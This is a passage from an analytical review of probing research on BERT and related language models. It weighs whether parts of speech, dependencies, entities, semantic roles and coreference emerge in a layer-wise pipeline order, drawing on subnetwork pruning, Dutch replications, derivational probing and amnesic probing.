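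For predicates, the weights are not clearly concentrated in any layers, just as in 2019. For arguments, the weights for some properties are concentrated in the same layers as those for dependencies and the three role schemes. These are mostly Proto-Agent properties, and they are the ones people associate with the subject of a sentence. Being stationary is in theory a Proto-Patient property, but human ratings link it to subjects, and its weights follow the same pattern.

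This fits Dowty's theory, which says that the argument with the most Proto-Agent properties becomes the subject. A probe can therefore do well by finding the subject, and it would use the layers that help with dependencies to do so. Kuznetsov and Gurevych warn that the match isn't strict. Also, a probe that has learned little can't show where the information is, so the weights for destruction, with an R² of 0.11, mean very little. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since being stationary and changing state are about equally hard to predict and only being stationary is an exception to its group.

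Proietti, Lebani and Lenci (2022), in *Does BERT Recognize an Agent?*, also found little sign that proto-roles are concentrated in particular layers. They used English BERT-large and tried to predict the properties of a verb's subject and object from the verb's vector alone. They compared the layers in groups of four and found no significant differences, only a slight peak at layers 13 to 16 of 24. They consider this consistent with the 2019 finding that semantic information lies in higher layers but is spread more widely. The result is much better evidence that the information is spread out than that it lies in higher layers. They also averaged each verb's vectors over all its sentences before comparing the layers, which removes much of what a particular context contributes.

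They tested single sentences at layer 16, using 50 pairs such as "Tony broke the window" and "The window broke". In 35 pairs, the subject's predicted properties were more agent-like in the sentence with an object, as they should be. In six of the 15 failures, the sentence without an object had the more animate subject, which suggests that the mapping partly relied on whether the subject was alive.

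### Sentences without clues

Readers can tell who did the kicking in "the ball was kicked by the boy" without using the grammar, because only the boy is animate. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, point out that earlier role probes, including those of 2019, used natural text, where many sentences probably contain such clues. They wrote sentences in which either participant could be the agent, such as "the tiger punched the panther", and tested BERT and three other models.

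BERT's vector for "the tiger punched the panther" was closer to its vector for "the panther punched the tiger" than to its vector for "the panther was punched by the tiger". Grammar therefore affected the vectors more than semantic roles did, and the main result held across layers. People who rated the similarity of such sentences gave more weight to the roles.

Denning and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to tell whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. They used 1,200 sentences in twelve constructions and tested each classifier on constructions it had not seen. Classifiers that used a layer's vectors were mostly less than 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that used BERT's attention weights did much better, and one set of weights in layer 11 gave 79% accuracy.

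These classifiers had a harder task than an edge probe because they mostly worked from one vector for the whole sentence and had to compare two sentences instead of labelling one word. The results suggest that the layer at which a role probe succeeds on newspaper text may partly reflect where the clues to a role become readable, and those clues could be easier to read than the roles themselves. The results don't show that the 2019 probes were wrong about PropBank roles.

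The best layer for probing semantic roles also varies across other models. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports where a role probe did best in two families of models that process text from left to right, GPT-2 and Pythia. The best layer was at 92% of the depth of GPT-2 Small and 71% of GPT-2 Medium, but at only 17%, 33% and 42% in three sizes of Pythia.

### Two schemes for dependencies

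Syntax also has competing annotation schemes. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues compared two of them in multilingual BERT in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020). Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly to each other. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives more prominence to function words such as auxiliaries and prepositions. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", UD puts "chased" at the top of the tree and links it directly to "room". SUD puts "has" at the top and links "chased" to "from", which links to "room".

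Kulmizev and colleagues used texts in 13 languages, annotated in both ways. At each layer, one structural probe estimated how far apart two words are in the tree, and another estimated how deep each word is. An algorithm then combined these estimates into a complete parse. The score was the share of words attached to the correct word above them in the tree.

Probes for both dependency schemes did best at layers 7 and 8, so the choice of scheme did not move dependencies to different layers, as the choice of role scheme had moved the predicate. These layers are higher than where the 2019 study had placed syntax. From layer 3 upward, the probes scored higher on average with UD than with the other scheme, by up to 3 points at layer 7 and by 4 points with a learned mixture of all layers.

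In some languages, the preference for UD or SUD varied by layer. Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish fitted SUD better, mostly in the first four and last two layers. At layers 7 and 8, where the parses were most accurate, this preference shrank in Basque and Turkish and almost vanished in Finnish. In Italian and Japanese, UD led by more than 10 points in those layers. A study that compared the schemes at a single layer could therefore overstate or understate the preference, depending on the language.

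Much of the preference for UD seems to come from the shape of the trees. SUD trees are taller, averaging 5.9 links against 4.2 for UD, because each function word can add a level. UD's advantage was larger in languages whose trees grew more from UD to SUD (a correlation of 0.82). Average dependency length had no such effect. Kulmizev and colleagues also cut all the corpora to the size of the smallest one, 3,664 sentences, and the gap between the schemes hardly changed. The German role data lack this kind of control.

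The annotation schemes and the measurement methods could each explain why dependencies stayed in place and part of the role task moved. The two dependency schemes agree on most links, including subjects and objects, and neither requires the probe to identify which group a verb belongs to. FrameNet does, so a larger shift is plausible. But Kulmizev and colleagues also located syntax by scoring each layer separately, whereas Kuznetsov and Gurevych relied on mixing weights. Scoring FrameNet and PropBank roles layer by layer might show peaks as close together as those of the two dependency schemes.

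## Which parts of the order other methods recover

Most reanalyses of the 2019 order still trained a classifier on frozen vectors but changed the statistics, the test sentences or the labels. Other researchers have pruned BERT, repeated the experiment in another language, followed a parse as it forms across the layers, or damaged BERT's vectors to find out what the model relies on. Several of these studies report reproducing the 2019 order, but the orders they reproduce are not all the same.

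### Pruning BERT down to one task

An ordinary probe adds new parameters to BERT, and a large enough probe can learn the task by itself. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) instead searched BERT-base for a subnetwork that performs a given task. A subnetwork is a copy of the model with some of its internal weights (not a probe's mixing weights) set to zero and the rest unchanged. The only addition is a classifier that turns the vectors of layer 12 into labels.

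BERT has far too many weights to try every combination, so the search learns gradually which ones to drop. It gives each group of weights, by default those of one neuron, a number θ that controls how likely the group is to survive. At every training step it draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and multiplies the group's weights by a mask:

S = σ((log(U / (1 − U)) + θ) / β)

mask = 1.2 × S − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1

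The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply S moves towards the ends of that range. A high θ makes S likely to be close to 1. The second line stretches the range a little so that a mask can be exactly 0 or 1. An S of 0.05 gives −0.04, which becomes 0, and an S of 0.95 gives 1.04, which becomes 1. Training then minimises

average error on the task + λ × average probability that a mask is above zero

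A larger λ removes more weights. Cao and colleagues keep λ at zero for the first quarter of training so the search finds a working network before it starts to prune.

They tested three tasks and compared the subnetworks with an ordinary probe that has one hidden layer. They also ran the search on a BERT that kept its word vectors but had random weights in all twelve layers. They scored parts of speech by accuracy, dependencies by the share of words with the correct parent and label, and entities by F1.

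| Task | Subnetwork | Ordinary probe | Subnetwork, random layers | All of BERT retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 93.4 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 95.7 |
| Dependency | 86.9 | 76.7 | 54.3 | 89.9 |
| Named entity | 87.9 | 84.8 | 68.1 | 93.7 |

The subnetworks beat the ordinary probe on all three tasks, and they have much less capacity to learn a task on their own. In the most restricted version, the search can only keep or drop each of 72 blocks of weights, six per layer. Those 72 yes-or-no choices still give high accuracy on parts of speech and dependencies, whereas the ordinary probe gets much worse once its parameters take up less than about 20,000 bits. Neither count includes the classifier on top, which both methods need. The subnetworks' scores are therefore hard to attribute to the probe learning the task itself.

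### Where the surviving weights lie

Cao and colleagues located each task by pruning as many weights as they could without losing too much accuracy, then counting the attention weights left in each layer. The weights for parts of speech lie lowest, followed by those for dependencies and then entities. In the BERT with random layers, the remaining weights are spread evenly across layers, so pruning doesn't produce an order by itself.

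The location of a subnetwork's surviving weights is closer to a stage in a pipeline than a mixing weight is. A mixing weight shows which layer a probe reads from, which may be far above the layer where the information first appeared. A subnetwork's classifier always reads from layer 12. If the search removes nearly all of a layer's weights, the skip connection passes the vectors on largely unchanged, so that layer contributes little to the task. If the surviving weights are near the bottom, the lower layers are enough for the task. Of the three readings of the 2019 claim, the result best supports an order of first appearance, because the penalty discourages the search from keeping upper layers that the task doesn't require.

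What counts as enough depends on the accuracy that the researchers require. Cao and colleagues chose the largest λ out of 1, 5, 25 and 125 that kept the score within 10% of a fully retrained BERT. For parts of speech, that threshold is about 86%, and the BERT with random layers reaches 86.2% with a λ of 25, so a model that has learned nothing about context can pass. The subnetwork that the rule selects scores higher, at 90.7%, but a stricter threshold would require it to get more of the difficult words right, and it might need higher layers to do that. For dependencies, the threshold is about 81%, far above what random layers achieve.

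The rule also leads to less pruning for entities than for the other two tasks. Judging by the published accuracies, it selects a λ of 25 for parts of speech and dependencies but only 5 for entities, because the entity score falls to 72.3 at 25. The weaker penalty leaves more weights in place, including some in the upper layers that a stronger one might have removed. This could account for part of the distance between entities and the other two tasks.

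Cao and colleagues describe the subnetworks as localized, which would fit the distinct-peaks reading, but they show the shares per layer only in a chart and don't measure how much the tasks overlap. They also tested no tasks from the upper end of the 2019 order, so their result doesn't show where semantic roles and coreference fall.

### The same tasks in Dutch

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* repeats edge probing in Dutch on four tasks, including coreference. It uses two 12-layer models, multilingual BERT and BERTje, a BERT trained only on Dutch. For parts of speech and dependencies, it uses two corpora annotated in the same way, one of Wikipedia articles and one of news. The mixing weights for each task were mostly the same in both corpora, which is some evidence that the genre of the text doesn't determine which layers matter most for a task.

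The researchers who studied BERTje conclude that it roughly follows the order parts of speech, entities, dependencies, coreference, and that this matches the order in the original 2019 paper. Cao and colleagues also report reproducing the 2019 order, but they put dependencies before entities. The 2019 paper contains support for both versions, since its abstract lists entities after parsing but its centres of gravity for BERT-large place entities in lower layers than dependencies. Entities and dependencies are also one of the pairs whose order Slobodkin and colleagues could reverse by changing the mix of context lengths. In all these studies, parts of speech come first.

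The Dutch order is at best an order of averages. The mixing weights peak in layers 5 to 9 and then decline, and the curves have peaks and valleys, so no single layer has all the useful information for a task. The researchers point out that a centre of gravity matches the peak of such a curve only if the curve is roughly bell-shaped. On every task, multilingual BERT peaks at a lower layer than BERTje, so a layer number found in one BERT doesn't carry over to another with the same number of layers. The researchers suggest that a model with a hundred languages and a large vocabulary has to start turning its vectors back into particular words earlier.

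Some of the gains behind the order are also very small. Accuracy on entities ranges only from 97.9% to 99.1%, so all the layers together can add little more than one percentage point. Accuracy is this high partly because the data include many stretches of text that are easy to recognise as not being names. Accuracy on coreference ranges from 63.0% to 72.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Information about coreference may appear late in these models, but the probes extract little of it at any layer.

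### Parts of speech that come and go

The same study examined parts of speech word by word, with a separate probe on each of the 13 layers of two models. All 26 probes were right on 85% of the words in the test set, so differences in accuracy between layers come only from the other 1,720 words.

A single layer for "parts of speech" is an average over word classes that follow different patterns across the layers. Scores for determiners, pronouns and other closed classes, which rarely gain new members, rise over the first six layers and then mostly stay level. Nouns reach their best scores quickly, while verbs keep improving through more layers. Scores for adjectives and adverbs rise and then fall in the upper layers. The probes more often mistake verbs for determiners in the lower half of the network, and more often confuse nouns with adjectives in the upper half.

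Some words have no clear layer at which their part of speech becomes readable. In a Dutch phrase meaning "the free but responsible man", the word for "but" is a conjunction. The BERTje probes label it an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10 and label it correctly at every other layer, including layer 0. The probes on multilingual BERT mislabel it from layer 3 to layer 7. The BERTje probes also label the adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, but not at layer 6. Since each layer has its own probe, some of these changes may be accidents of training. Still, a reading of the pipeline claim based on where a label first appears assumes that the label stays readable in later layers, which is not the case for these words.

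The researchers advise people who use BERT's vectors in other software to combine several layers instead of choosing the best one. This suggests that tasks don't each have their own narrow band of layers.

### Small phrases before the whole clause

Comparing tasks is always difficult because they differ in their labels, their data and often their texts. *Derivational Probing* avoids much of this difficulty by staying within a single task. It asks in what order BERT builds the parts of one dependency tree, and considers three possibilities. BERT might form small phrases first and join them into a clause later (bottom-up), build the main structure of the clause first and fill in the phrases later (top-down), or do both at the same rate (parallel).

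Their probe learns a matrix B, which turns BERT's word vectors into new ones whose distances match distances in the tree. For words i and j, the estimated distance is

d(i, j) = ‖B mᵢ − B mⱼ‖

The vector mᵢ for word i is a learned mixture of the layers from 0 up to the one being tested, as in the cumulative probes of 2019. In "The concert caused a major stir", "The" and "stir" are three links apart, because the path between them goes through "concert" and "caused". After training, an algorithm builds a tree by repeatedly adding the closest unconnected word.

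The researchers then score two sets of links separately and calculate an expected layer for each. One set links "caused" to "concert" and "stir", forming the clause's basic structure, and the other links the words within the small phrases "The concert" and "a major stir".

They took 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, 40,000 of them for training, and sorted them by the kinds of phrase attached to the main verb. The four groups were

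- a subject and an object, as in the example above
- a subject and a prepositional phrase ("The match ended in a goalless draw")
- a subject and a noun that describes it ("Her parents were music professors")
- a subject, an object and a prepositional phrase ("The film received positive reviews from critics").

The links that form the basic structure of the clause have the highest expected layer in all four groups, in both BERT-base and BERT-large. All eight comparisons give this result, each averaged over five training runs, so it is unlikely to be an accident of training. The comparisons also use the same probe, sentences and kind of label for both sets of links, which is impossible when comparing parts of speech with coreference. Their main weakness is still that they don't control for distance.

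*Derivational Probing* shows only that, on average, BERT's vectors reflect local syntactic structure in earlier layers than global structure. The 2019 sequence orders whole tasks such as parsing, and doesn't cover the steps a traditional parser took within that task, such as joining small phrases into clauses. The local-to-global order doesn't establish whether syntax as a whole precedes semantics, and the two were hardly distinguishable on the SentEval tasks.

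### Word forms and constructions

The broadest recent support for the order comes from an October 2025 version of *Model Internal Sleuthing*, by Michael Li and Nishant Subramani. They tested eight tasks on 25 models, from BERT to much larger and newer ones, and reported the classical order throughout. Parts of speech and dependencies came early, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations late. These three bands are coarser than the 2019 sequence, so they support at most an order of averages. They don't separate parts of speech from dependencies, the step on which subnetwork probing gives its clearest result. They also place relations late, whereas the 2019 mixing weights for relations were nearly uniform.

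The version published in July 2026 focuses on the dictionary form of single words and their inflection, such as tense or number. A linear probe can identify a word's dictionary form well in the early layers and less well in deeper ones, but it can read inflection throughout the model. Inflection therefore looks like one of the stripes that Niu and colleagues proposed, and its flat curve resembles that of Jawahar and colleagues' tense probe.

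Probes for inflection and probes for dictionary forms also differ in what they have to learn. When Li and Subramani replaced the true labels with arbitrary ones, the inflection probes lost 40 to 60 percentage points in most languages, but the dictionary-form probes did about as well as before. The dictionary-form probes evidently memorise which vector goes with which word. Their decline in deeper layers shows that words become harder to recognise there, as Kunz and Kuhlmann had already found in BERT, and it isn't evidence of a first step of linguistic analysis.

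Some researchers avoid classifiers and examine how BERT's vectors group together. Liu and Wu (2026) collected sentences from fiction with four constructions. In a resultative, such as "she hammered the metal flat", the last word describes the outcome of the action. In a caused-motion sentence, the action makes something move ("he kicked the ball into the garden"). A ditransitive has two objects ("John gave Mary a book"), and the "way" construction describes progress ("they fought their way out"). One of their measures requires no training because it compares distances within each group of vectors with distances between groups. Liu and Wu describe BERT's representation of the constructions as hierarchical. This is weak evidence that syntax precedes semantics, because each construction combines a sentence pattern with a meaning, and either could be responsible if the four groups separate at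 some layer.

### Whether BERT uses what a probe finds

If BERT works like a pipeline, the layer at which it builds a parse should affect what it does next. *Derivational Probing* tested this with subject-verb agreement. BERT had to prefer "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" to the same sentence with "avoids", even though the noun nearest the verb is singular. The researchers hid one word at a time, recorded the probability BERT gave to that word, and combined these probabilities into a score for the whole sentence.

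They then compared the expected layers of successful and failed cases and concluded that the layer at which the clause takes shape affects performance even when the final parse is correct, and that there may be an optimal depth for it. But BERT-base chose the grammatical sentence in 984 of 1,000 cases, leaving only 16 failures, and the error bars reflect five training runs of the probe, not the small number of sentences. The failures may also differ from the successes in some other way that affects both the parse and the choice of verb.

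Intervening in the model gives better evidence. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT-base's final vectors and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. If BERT relies on the fact that a hidden word is a noun, it should make more mistakes once its vectors no longer show this. The removal goes as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the vectors.
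2. Find the directions in space that the classifier relies on, and flatten the vectors along them. If the classifier used only the first number in the vector (3, 5, 2), the result would be (0, 5, 2).
3. Train a new classifier on the flattened vectors and repeat, until a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

Each round removes about as many directions as the property has labels, and BERT-base's vectors have only 768 dimensions. Removing a property with many labels would hurt BERT's predictions even if BERT never used that property, so Elazar and colleagues compared each removal with removing the same number of random directions. The table shows results for hidden words, which BERT was trained to predict. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

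| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words predicted before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 675 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 240 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entity | 90.7 | 95 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
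| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The clearest results are for parts of speech. Removing the directions that encode the 12 coarse tags lowers performance by 21 percentage points more than removing the same number of random directions. BERT therefore still depends on parts of speech, the lowest task in the 2019 order, at the very top of the network. A pipeline could produce this result, since every later program can still use its tags, but the result contradicts the idea that the upper layers no longer use word classes and process meaning instead.

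The row for dependencies is uninformative. The procedure removed 820 directions from a space of 768 dimensions, which leaves nothing, so removing random directions does exactly the same damage. In a second experiment, BERT could see the words it had to predict, and the procedure removed 738 directions for dependencies. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%, and removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for predicting words, but almost all of the drop to 7.1% comes from the number of directions removed.

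Phrase boundaries show the opposite pattern to parts of speech. A probe can read them from the final layer with more than 83% accuracy, yet removing them hardly affects BERT's predictions of hidden words and improves its predictions of visible words by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage and no longer need them at the end. If so, phrase boundaries would matter at one depth and not at another, which is the kind of evidence the pipeline claim requires. It would also mean that probes can read a property many layers after BERT has stopped using it. Removing the boundaries from the final vectors can't confirm the suggestion, because all twelve layers have already run by then.

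Elazar and colleagues conclude more generally that a probe's accuracy is unrelated to how much BERT relies on a property. For the six properties with visible words, the rank correlation between the two is close to zero (p = 0.87). But raw accuracy is a poor measure here. The entity probe is right 93.5% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would be right 86.1% of the time. If we instead rank the probes by their improvement over such guessing, the correlation with the drop in word prediction rises to 0.77 (p ≈ 0.10). Six properties are too few to establish or rule out a relation. The phrase boundary result supports their warning better than the correlation does.

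The removal may also take away other information, because properties of words are correlated. Directions that reveal a word's part of speech may also reveal its position in the sentence, for example. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its word-prediction step. With the 12 part-of-speech tags restored, accuracy on hidden words rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. With dependency labels restored, it recovered only to 20.5%. They take a full recovery as a sign that the removed property explains the damage. But the correct tag of a hidden word is a strong hint that BERT did not have before, so it could also make up for unrelated damage.

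The pipeline claim requires later tasks to depend on earlier ones, so the effect of erasure on those later tasks matters more than its effect on word prediction. To test this dependence by erasure, a researcher would have to remove part-of-speech information at a low layer, run the remaining layers, and check whether this reduced accuracy on semantic roles at higher layers more than removing random directions did.

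Li and Subramani intervened in the opposite way, by adding to a word's vector. They shifted the vector in a direction associated with a different inflection and checked whether a classifier changed its answer. It usually did at most depths, although in some models the effect was much weaker in certain layers. They didn't measure whether the shift also changes the words that the model predicts.
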